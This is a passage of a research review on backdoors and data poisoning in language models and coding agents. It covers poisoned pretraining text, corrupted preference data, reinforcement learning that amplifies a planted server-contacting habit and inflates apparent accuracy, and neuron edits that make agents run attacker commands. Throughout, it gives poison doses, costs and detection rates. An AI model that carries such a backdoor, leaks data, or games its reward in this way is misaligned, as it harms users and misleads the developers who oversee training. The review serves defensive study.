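The next table shows the results for the prose documents at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs. The first four percentage columns show the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. The last column shows the share of single attempts that did.

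| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
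| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor could have been present despite the low figures after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It became visible once supervised fine-tuning taught them that format. Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the results only a little in this pipeline, though whether reinforcement learning can amplify a weak backdoor is a separate question.

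The largest agent ran the payload in about half of its single attempts with the ordinary trigger, and in fewer than one in fifty with the rare one. If the rare-trigger attempts had been independent, 32 of them would have produced the payload at least once on about 44% of prompts. They did so on only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts, where roughly one attempt in six ran the payload. An attacker may therefore gain very little from repeating the rare trigger in an unsuitable context.

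Success rose with model size for both triggers but varied a lot between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three finished 1.7-billion-parameter agents and from 87.9% to 96.7% across the 4-billion-parameter agents, so the increase from the middle size to the largest is fairly convincing. With the rare trigger, the largest agents ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, which overlaps with the range for the middle size.

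Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never produced the payload on a standard set of terminal tasks without the trigger.

### The ordinary trigger and the grid worlds

The company's file paths resemble the in-distribution triggers that Ashcraft and colleagues used in their grid worlds, but the relative difficulty of in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers seems to be reversed. In the two lava worlds, runs with the out-of-distribution trigger succeeded more often than runs with in-distribution ones, whereas the language models responded far more often to the ordinary trigger than to the strange one.

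This is probably because a language model is trained on billions of words about companies, files and software, so it can attach the payload to a concept it has already learned, while a grid-world agent has to learn the trigger pattern from scratch. The finished agents also responded to paths that were not in the poisoned data. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned data.

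But the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects the kind of request as well as the trigger. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a normal step. The rare trigger appeared alongside unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs. The researchers had removed any of these that involved downloading or installing something, so the agent had to abandon the user's task to produce the payload.

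The controls do not show how much the company's name contributed and how much the setup request did. Hu and colleagues tested the rare-trigger prompts without the trigger, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. They report no matching test that removes only the company's name from the setup requests. Clean models never produced the payload on these requests, but they had never read the attacker's web address and could hardly have reproduced it. Some of the 92.7% may come from agents that learned to use the attacker's program for setup requests in general.

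If so, the backdoor would harm more users but also be easier to notice. Even a precise ordinary trigger carries some of this risk, as it did in the grid worlds. The company named in the path might be the first to see the payload when it tests the agent on its own machines.

### Results with less poison

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poison rate for the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare trigger and one training run at each rate. In 32 attempts per prompt, the payload appeared at least once on 20.0% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. At the lowest poison rate, this was about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the payload appeared in about 22 of 32,000 individual outputs (0.07%). The backdoor was very weak but still present, since the payload never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

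With 250 documents, the success rate in the agent study was zero for every model and trigger tested. This result is not directly comparable with the near-constant count, because the agent study's documents averaged about 200 tokens and those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. A fairer comparison is the agent study's run with 2,500 documents, which held about 500,000 tokens in total. The attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time in that run, although roughly the same amount of text had made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish when it saw the trigger. The difference is probably because the agents had to produce a precise command instead of gibberish, and because only the agents went through post-training.

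One of the additional runs fits neither a fixed-count nor a fixed-percentage rule for how much poisoned data an attack needs. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare trigger. In the main experiment, models of the same size averaged 4.0%, despite having about ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poison rate. The 4-billion-parameter model, with the same 50,000 documents in a larger corpus, reached only 0.8%. These low-dose figures come from single runs, so chance may explain much of the pattern, and they are too weak a basis for a scaling law.

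The largest gap in the data concerns the most dangerous result, the ordinary trigger in a 4-billion-parameter model. The study reports results for only two amounts of poison: 250 documents, which had no effect, and about 500,000, which gave 92.7%. The attack could start to work anywhere between those amounts.

### The cost at 15 trillion tokens

A large open model such as K2-Horizon is pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the corpus in the agent study. The amount of poisoned data an attacker would need at that scale depends on whether an attack requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the corpus.

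| If the attacker needs | Poisoned tokens | Share of the corpus | Documents | Result at that level in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 long documents, whatever the corpus | 420,000 | 0.0000028% | 250 | Gibberish when triggered, before post-training |
| 0.0005% of the corpus | 75 million | 0.0005% | 375,000 | Agent runs the payload on 1.4% of prompts, rare trigger |
| 100 million tokens, whatever the corpus | 100 million | 0.00067% | 500,000 | Agent runs the payload on 92.7% of prompts, ordinary trigger |
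| 0.1% of the corpus | 15 billion | 0.1% | 75 million | The same 92.7% |

The last two rows describe the same experiment. Its main runs all used a corpus of 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% is 100 million tokens, so they don't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed count of tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the fixed share would be 150 times larger than the fixed count. Souly and colleagues found that the count stayed nearly constant for a simple payload, which is some reason to favour a fixed count, but no one has systematically varied the corpus size for the agent attack. Their result would also have to hold for a corpus nearly 60 times larger than their largest one.

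Generating the text with a language model is cheap in every case. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 420,000 tokens would cost less than a dollar, 100 million would cost $100 and 15 billion would cost $15,000. Placing the text in a training corpus is harder. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker using comment sections would have to post nearly 13 million comments to get 500,000 documents into the corpus, and about 1.9 billion to get 75 million in. A small group could perhaps post 13 million comments with automated tools, but would struggle to post 1.9 billion without anyone noticing.

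Even the estimate of 6,300 comments for 250 documents may be too low. The comments in that study averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so about 34 of them would equal one document of 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would have to post more than 200,000 comments. Attackers could instead publish long documents on their own websites. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can put a billion tokens on a website, though a developer could exclude such a site with a single rule.

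### Differences from production models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion, an eighth of the size of Olmo 3. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size without levelling off. Their concern is reasonable, but three model sizes are too few to support a forecast.

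Larger models do not always retain more of what they learn from poisoned text. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned with text that favoured one company over its rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the poison raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after clean supervised fine-tuning. For the largest model, the effect was 19.0 points before fine-tuning and 2.6 after. However, this attack had no trigger, and clean training may correct a general bias more easily than a response to a rare input.

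The agent study included no mid-training, and its post-training was short by commercial standards. For the 4-billion-parameter model, post-training took about 17 hours, and the reinforcement learning used 200 tasks that each needed a single command. The finished agents matched the reference command exactly only 11.5% of the time on the standard terminal test, far below what people expect from a coding agent today. More clean training could weaken the backdoor, as it did in Pythia.

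Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put the poison directly into the training corpus, so it never had to pass a developer's filters. Filters might catch many of the documents behind Souly and colleagues' figure of 250, because a large part of each one is gibberish. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu and colleagues' poison consists of plausible claims in technical prose, so it may well be harder to remove, but they did not test it against rewriting or any other production filter.

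## Experiments on the reinforcement learning stage of language models

In the pretraining experiments, the attacker had no influence on the later reinforcement learning. Other researchers have poisoned that stage directly, or planted a backdoor just before it and measured how clean reinforcement learning affected the backdoor. At this stage a language model learns from rewards, as a grid-world agent does, but most of the details differ.

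| | Grid-world agent in LavaWorld | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The seven by seven squares ahead of the agent | The prompt, plus whatever the model has written and any results its tools have returned |
| Action | Go forward, turn left or turn right | Write the next token; researchers often treat a whole answer as one action |
| Reward | Between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, more for arriving sooner; otherwise 0 | Usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a score from a network that predicts human preferences |
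| Episode | Up to 250 steps | One prompt and one answer, sometimes with tool use in between |
| Weights at the start | Random | Pretrained, and usually fine-tuned |
| Attacker's access | Runs the training, adds the trigger and rewrites the reward in two of ten copies | Mislabels human judgements, adds problems to the training set, or poisons an earlier stage |

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version of the language-model set-up. Each episode began with a question on a subject such as mathematics, medicine or databases. The model could run at most one computer command before answering, and a program compared its answer with the correct one.

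### Scoring answers against each other

Many developers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for this stage. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group replaces the estimate that the Atari agents got from a value network. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, write the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

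where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, which gives

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx 1.73,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58$$

Training then makes the right answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. When only one of $G$ answers is right, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 for 16 answers, so it counts for more in a larger group.

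The program checks only the final answer. If a response with the right answer also includes a harmful action, training makes that action more likely too. If the harmful action is the reason the answer was right, responses that include it will keep scoring higher than the ones they are compared with. But an action with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each response appears in only about 0.4% of groups of four, so GRPO can rarely reinforce it.

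### Poisoned human feedback

Early work on this stage studied human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores the language model's output. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator's goal is a model that complies with any harmful request containing that word.

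Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The model still picked the harmless answer 74.5% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present.

Getting the backdoor into the language model took far more poisoned data. The backdoor appeared in the finished models, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, only when the attacker had mislabelled about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Rando and Tramèr point out that the annotator can write prompts but can't choose or score the answers the model produces during reinforcement learning. The 5% figure assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and doesn't check the labels.

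A poison rate of 3% was too low for the backdoor to work after one pass through the data. After two passes it worked, but less well than with a rate of 5% and one pass, even though the model had been trained on more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr therefore suspect that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite in pretraining and fine-tuning, but the two results may not conflict, since showing a model the same prompts twice is different from showing it new ones.

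Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the stages separately in four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The payload was again compliance with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse, about 90 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, raised the attack success rate above 90%. Clean reinforcement learning on human preferences then cut it almost to zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference data but none of the fine-tuning data also had little effect, but the backdoor worked when they poisoned both stages.

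This makes the earlier 5% figure harder to interpret. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned data in fine-tuning, but they report that the attack works without this step. The two studies used different models, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

Poisoning both stages may work because a corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model writes one, and poisoned fine-tuning ensures that it sometimes does. Results from direct preference optimisation support this explanation, since that method learns from answers already in the dataset and doesn't need the model to write them. Using it, Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison only 2% of the preference data and no fine-tuning data to reach a 100% success rate on their smallest model.

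A trigger can be an emotional tone rather than a secret word. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) poisoned preference data so that a model would help with violent requests when the user sounded angry. It also used direct preference optimisation, which isn't strictly reinforcement learning. The backdoor responded to angry phrases that were not in the training data more reliably than earlier attacks built on fixed triggers. This trigger is in-distribution, since some users will be angry anyway.

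### Clean training that leaves a backdoor in place

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. The *Sleeper Agents* models inserted security flaws into code when triggered, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They continued to do so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the behaviour became slightly more common, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a side effect of greater capability.

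Later experiments with agents have mostly had similar results. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues trained a model to handle retail customers' requests using software tools, with a backdoor that made it send a customer's private information to the attacker. They then ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding the model for completing them. After three passes, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

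Boisvert and colleagues explain that the agent can leak the information and still finish the task, so the reward doesn't penalize the leak. That is plausible, but even a payload that ruined the task might have survived, because the training tasks didn't contain the trigger and the agent had no occasion to carry out the payload and lose the reward. Wang and colleagues suggested that their backdoors in simulated races and sumo matches survived for the same reason.

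Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through two stages of clean training in coding agents with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO on software tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to resist fine-tuning, the rate was 74% before reinforcement learning and 76% after it.

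The paper also reports that reinforcement learning sometimes increases attack success. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which the trigger appeared early in a task, where the success rate rose from 6% to 12% in one model and from 34% to 42% in another. Each figure is based on one attempt at each of 100 prompts, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The evidence that the backdoors survived is much stronger than the evidence that they became more effective. The pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was similarly stable during reinforcement learning.

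### Poisoned problems with a program as the judge

Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor even when a program checks the answers and there are no human judgements to falsify. The attacker adds poisoned problems to the training set without changing the program. The researchers added 200 such problems to each of three training sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science problems and 10,000 programming problems, for an average poison rate of about 2%.

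The attack used problems on which the model tended to earn the reward when it also complied with a harmful request, and earned nothing when it refused. Models that normally refuse such requests will occasionally comply if asked often enough. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so it can reinforce the occasional compliant answer and make such answers more common. In TrojDRL, the attacker wrote a reward that favoured the payload. Here the reward came from a checker that marked answers correctly, but the choice of problems made the reward favour the payload too.

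The next table gives the mathematics results. The attack success rate is the share of triggered harmful requests for which at least one of eight answers was harmful.

| Model | Attack success before reinforcement learning | After clean training | After poisoned training | Maths accuracy, clean training | Maths accuracy, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
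| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

The clean-training column controls for the trigger's wording, a long set of instructions that might have made a model comply even without a backdoor. Models trained on clean problems rarely complied when given the same instructions, so the poisoning accounts for most of the increase. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who measured only that would not have noticed the backdoor.

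Allowing eight attempts makes the rates higher than they would be for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, a 13% chance of success on each would produce the 67.1% rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The true single-attempt rate is probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on certain requests. The same calculation gives about 2% per attempt before poisoning.

Within the Qwen family, attack success falls as the models get larger, in mathematics, science and programming alike. Hu and colleagues found the reverse with their pretraining backdoor. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the success rate was 47.0% at 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% at 7, 14 and 32 billion. The payload may explain part of the difference between studies, since a larger model might be better at refusing harmful requests but no better at detecting that it is leaking data. Three or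 four sizes per study are too few to tell, and none of these results supports a general claim that larger models are safer or more vulnerable.

Guo and colleagues also mixed the 200 poisoned problems with different amounts of clean data, and the attack succeeded about as often each time. This agrees with the finding from pretraining and fine-tuning that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, and not with Rando and Tramèr's suspicion that the poisoned share of the data is what matters.

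Backdoors also seem to carry over to new kinds of tasks better when they come from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the backdoor from reinforcement learning worked on 81.9% of harmful tasks of unfamiliar kinds, such as misuse of software tools, compared with 38.9% for the one from fine-tuning. The two backdoors had different triggers, so the training method may not be the only cause of the gap. But Rando and Tramèr had also found that the backdoor from their poisoned data worked on new topics only after reinforcement learning, not after fine-tuning alone.

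This backdoor is less of a threat than its success rate suggests, because somebody has to type the long trigger, and the most likely person is a user who wants the harmful answer and has other ways to get it. On the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a published method that uses persuasion to get around refusals succeeded on 62% to 84% of requests, depending on the benchmark. In the poisoned model, the trigger alone succeeded on 59% to 72%. Using both together raised the range to 72.5% to 95.5%, so the backdoor does help, but mostly people who could already get much of what they wanted.

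### Clean training that makes a hidden behaviour stronger

In all the experiments with clean reinforcement learning so far, the payload lowered the reward or had no effect on it. Lai and colleagues chose a payload that could raise it. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on data that included a few examples of an assistant sending the user's question to an outside server and using the reply. The attacker ran the server, which held the correct answer to every question in the training and test sets. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of their answers. The researchers then ran GRPO on clean problems, with a reward the attacker had not tampered with.

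The models learned to contact the server in 40% to 98% of their answers to the training problems. On unfamiliar questions, the rate was 13% to 30%.

These ranges combine two versions of the attack. The version with the highest rates had no trigger, and the model could contact the server on any prompt, so this was a hidden behavior but not strictly a backdoor. In this version, Qwen3-8B reached nearly 100% on training problems and about 20% on unfamiliar ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98% and 13%, although three repeat runs ended between 40% and 65% on training problems.

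The other version had a trigger, a piece of ordinary text that already appeared in many of the clean training prompts. Qwen3-8B's rate on unfamiliar questions rose from about 1% to about 30% when the trigger was present and stayed at zero when it was absent. Haiku's rate rose to about 73% with the trigger, but the model also contacted the server on about 7% of prompts without the trigger. The paper does not make clear whether Haiku's figures come from training problems or unfamiliar ones.

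### The mechanism and its limits

In the four-answer example, suppose the model fails a hard problem on three attempts of its own and gets the correct answer from the server on the fourth. The fourth attempt has an advantage of 1.73, so training makes the model more likely to contact the server, which leads to more correct answers and more reinforcement. On an easy problem, all four attempts succeed, so contacting the server brings no advantage. The effect should therefore be weaker when a model can already solve most of its training problems.

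In one run with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the training problems rose from 44% to 97% while the share of answers that used the attacker's server rose from 2% to 97%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the server. A developer watching the accuracy curve would have thought training was going very well.

Lai and colleagues also cite timing as evidence for the mechanism. In their main Qwen run, answers that used the server began to have a higher advantage at about step 80, before the model started to contact the server more often. However, the paper reports a contact rate of exactly 0% for the first 144 steps, and a behaviour that never occurs can't have an advantage. The 0% may be rounded or smoothed. The parallel rise in accuracy and server use is better evidence.

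The behaviour did not grow when the researchers repeated the 600 steps of reinforcement learning on a second Qwen model, fine-tuned with less poisoned data and without a trigger. They give the lower poison rate as 2%, but say in an appendix that the poisoned share was below 1% in all their experiments, so the threshold for growth is uncertain.

A rough calculation suggests why the model would have to contact the server at some minimum rate before GRPO could reinforce the behavior. Each step of the Qwen runs used 16 prompts with four answers each, or 64 answers. If the model contacts the server in 0.1% of its answers, this happens about once every 16 steps, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce it if it increases the reward. At 0.001%, it happens about once every 1,560 steps, so the run would probably end before it happened at all.

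The attacker needed far fewer poisoned examples with a trigger. In Qwen3-8B, the triggered behaviour became common at 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while the version without a trigger took about 3,000 to reach a similar level. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because the untriggered version has to overcome the model's tendency to answer directly on every prompt. In Haiku, nine poisoned examples were enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the triggered version.

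The attack also works only if the training environment allows internet connections, the server stays online, and the fine-tuning data resembles the problems used for reinforcement learning. The server in these experiments had perfect answers, which an attacker could match only if the developer trained on public problems or if a stronger model could solve them. If the developer blocks outside connections during training, contacting the server brings no benefit, so reinforcement learning has no tendency to make the behaviour more common.

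### A planted preference and a refusal

The attacker can also use the server to teach the model to promote a product. Lai and colleagues had the server attach a product recommendation to its correct answers. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its own answers, and GRPO reinforced the whole text because the answer was right. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the model named the promoted brand 7% of the time at the start of training and 68% after 380 steps. The brand it had named most often at the start fell from 64% to 21%.

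Insecure code spread in the same way. After training with 300 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B wrote code with a particular security flaw on 72% of unfamiliar programming tasks, up from 6%, even when it didn't contact the server. In a control run with no poisoned examples, the rate stayed at 2%. The rate for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model rose much less, from 8–12% to 18–22%, but that model had seen only 30 to 50 poisoned examples.

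Claude Haiku 4.5 did not learn the brand preference because it refused to copy the recommendation, and GRPO can't reinforce text that the model doesn't write. In one answer it wrote, "That appears to be an attempt to get me to advertise a product." Lai and colleagues credit Haiku's safety training for the refusal, but the model still learned to send questions to the server. They do not report testing Haiku with insecure code, so it is unknown whether it would also have refused a less obvious addition.

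### When reinforcement learning removes, leaves or strengthens a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues give a formula for the effect of one small step of clean training on a backdoor:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

The backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$ is high when the model is unlikely to produce the payload after seeing the trigger. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The gradients $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ point in the directions in which the backdoor loss and the developer's own loss, respectively, rise fastest. A step that lowers the developer's loss also strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, weakens it if they point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles.

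They derived this for fine-tuning and warn that it doesn't predict a full training run or the effects of reinforcement learning. As a rough guide, though, it fits the experiments with clean rewards.

| Study | Payload | Likely effect of the payload on the clean reward | Attack success before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Comply with harmful requests | Lowers it | Over 90%, then near zero |
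| Boisvert and colleagues | Leak customer data | None | 99.7%, then 99.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Send passwords and keys | None | 20%, then 20% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with trigger | Get the answer from a server | Raises it | About 1%, then about 30% |

*Sleeper Agents* is harder to fit into this pattern, since a reward for harmless answers should count against insecure code. However, it can do so only if the training prompts set off the payload. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the clean preference data consisted largely of harmful requests, so training could suppress compliance without including the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't count on the training prompts overlapping with it in this way. Only one of the four studies used a payload that increased the reward, so the claim that training strengthens such payloads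 needs more tests, especially with payloads that don't involve a server containing correct answers.

Several findings from toy agents reappear in language models. A few dozen poisoned examples produced behaviour that reinforcement learning could then reward, much as practice with the better bow did for the treacherous-turn agents. Inputs similar to the trigger also set off the backdoor, as similar wall colours did in Colorful Memory. Lai and colleagues tried nine triggers in Qwen3-8B before reinforcement learning, and with the least precise of them, the model contacted the server on 28% to 29% of prompts without the trigger.

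The overlap between planted and accidental misbehaviour in Absent Supervisor also carries over to language models. The reward in the server experiments didn't penalise outside help, so a model that found a source of correct answers by itself, without an attacker, would have had the same incentive to keep using it.

Lai and colleagues' attacker did not need access to the reward, because the chosen payload already earned reward. The attacker still had to poison the fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing text on the web, but this may not always be necessary. Even at the lowest poison rate that Hu and colleagues tested, their agent ran the payload about as often as Lai and colleagues' models contacted the server before reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' payload did not help the agent solve a task, so there was no reason for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. An experiment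 that planted a useful payload through pretraining text would show whether an attacker who can only publish on the web could exploit the same effect.

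## Experiments with tampered models that run coding agents

Someone who publishes a finished model can add a backdoor to it directly, without having to get it through another developer's training. Open-weight models are now good enough to run coding agents on a user's own computer, and the copy a user downloads is often not the original release. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that it may be a version somebody else has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model and then uploaded to a public site such as Hugging Face. That person could have added a backdoor, and so could an employee of the original developer who can change the weights before release.

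A developer can also download a dataset and fine-tune a model on it herself. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues in Microsoft's Defender Research group and AI Red Team, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A developer who downloads a dataset can read the examples and decide how to train on them, while one who downloads a checkpoint gets only the weights.

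### When the payload is an action

A language model only produces text. A program called a harness connects it to its tools, picks the tool calls out of its output and runs them, often with all of the user's privileges. Somebody has to read and act on a backdoored chatbot's gibberish or bad advice before it does much harm, but the harness may run a backdoored agent's valid tool call within seconds.

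Malicious code is an intermediate case between text and action. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models to write malicious code into particular codebases. Such code is text when the model produces it, so it has to get past any review or tests, and it does damage only when someone runs it.

A payload that takes actions can also be very short, because a single command can fetch a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that program long after publishing the model. But the command runs only if it is in exactly the format the harness requires.

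Among earlier studies of backdoored agents, *Watch Out for Your Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguished triggers in the user's request from triggers in what the agent observes or in its own reasoning. According to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the agents in these early studies did fairly short tasks and wrote their actions as ordinary text for a particular program to interpret. Modern harnesses offer tools through standard interfaces, so one malicious tool call may work in several of them.

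### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker can put a backdoor into a finished network without retraining it, as the edited Atari agents had already shown. Zeng and colleagues did the same to three language models that can run agents: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites a few neurons that normally have almost no effect on the model's predictions. Each rewritten neuron adds roughly one token of the payload when the trigger is present.

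The attack on Nemotron changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. With only 23 example sessions to fit the edit, it succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, and the payload never appeared in the sessions without a trigger. Qwen was harder to control: the success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

These rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers checked whether the model would have predicted the whole payload, a harmless command that prints a marker, but they did not run the command. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that when Nemotron wrote its own output, it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions and, in one set-up, in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. The article also describes a demonstration in which an edited Nemotron worked normally on a broken server for three turns,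 then downloaded and ran a remote script inside a test container. So the complete attack can work, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate its success rate.

Zeng and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an edit of this kind has to disturb the model's ordinary behaviour:

$$\text{average shift}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}}+\varepsilon$$

The shift is the largest change in the probability of any set of next tokens, averaged over the ordinary inputs the proof covers. $\kappa$ measures how much the model's predictions change when the chosen neurons are switched off. The attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like. In Nemotron and Qwen, the researchers could switch off 128 neurons and keep $\kappa$ below 0.001, which limits the first term to about 2.2 percentage points. The proof assumes that the network's internal signals separate triggered inputs cleanly from ordinary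 ones, and it gives no bound for ordinary inputs outside the covered set.

Ordinary tests gave little sign of the edit. The unedited Qwen model solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and two edited versions each solved 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points.

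### Models that edit other models

An AI agent can do much of this work. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea behind Lazarus by itself in February 2026. In November 2026, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had AI agents edit models that take both images and text. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports attack success rates of 93% to 100% on content moderation, for less than $30 of AI usage per model.

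*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports an even lower cost for language models, $1.74 per run, with an attack success rate of 99.2%. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra edited small image classifiers and reached 100% on the chosen triggers. Making a tampered model therefore takes little skill or money, but the attacker still has to get somebody to use it.

### Marks left in the weights

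The Lazarus edit leaves unusual patterns in the weights, and it does not use the cryptography that Goldwasser and colleagues used to prove that a backdoor can be undetectable. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that needs no clean copy of the model and was built with the help of AI agents. The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

That false-alarm rate would be a problem for a public model site. If 10 of 10,000 models contained such an edit, the detector would catch about nine of them but also flag about 967 clean models, so only about one in a hundred flagged models would have been tampered with. The detector may also catch fewer than 91% of new attacks, because the edited checkpoints in the test came from the same method and three base models as those used to build it.

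The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect each checkpoint directly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.1% of the edited checkpoints but wrongly judged 41.2% of them clean. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited checkpoints but gave no verdict on 99% of the clean ones, so an honest publisher could rarely use it to show that a checkpoint was clean.

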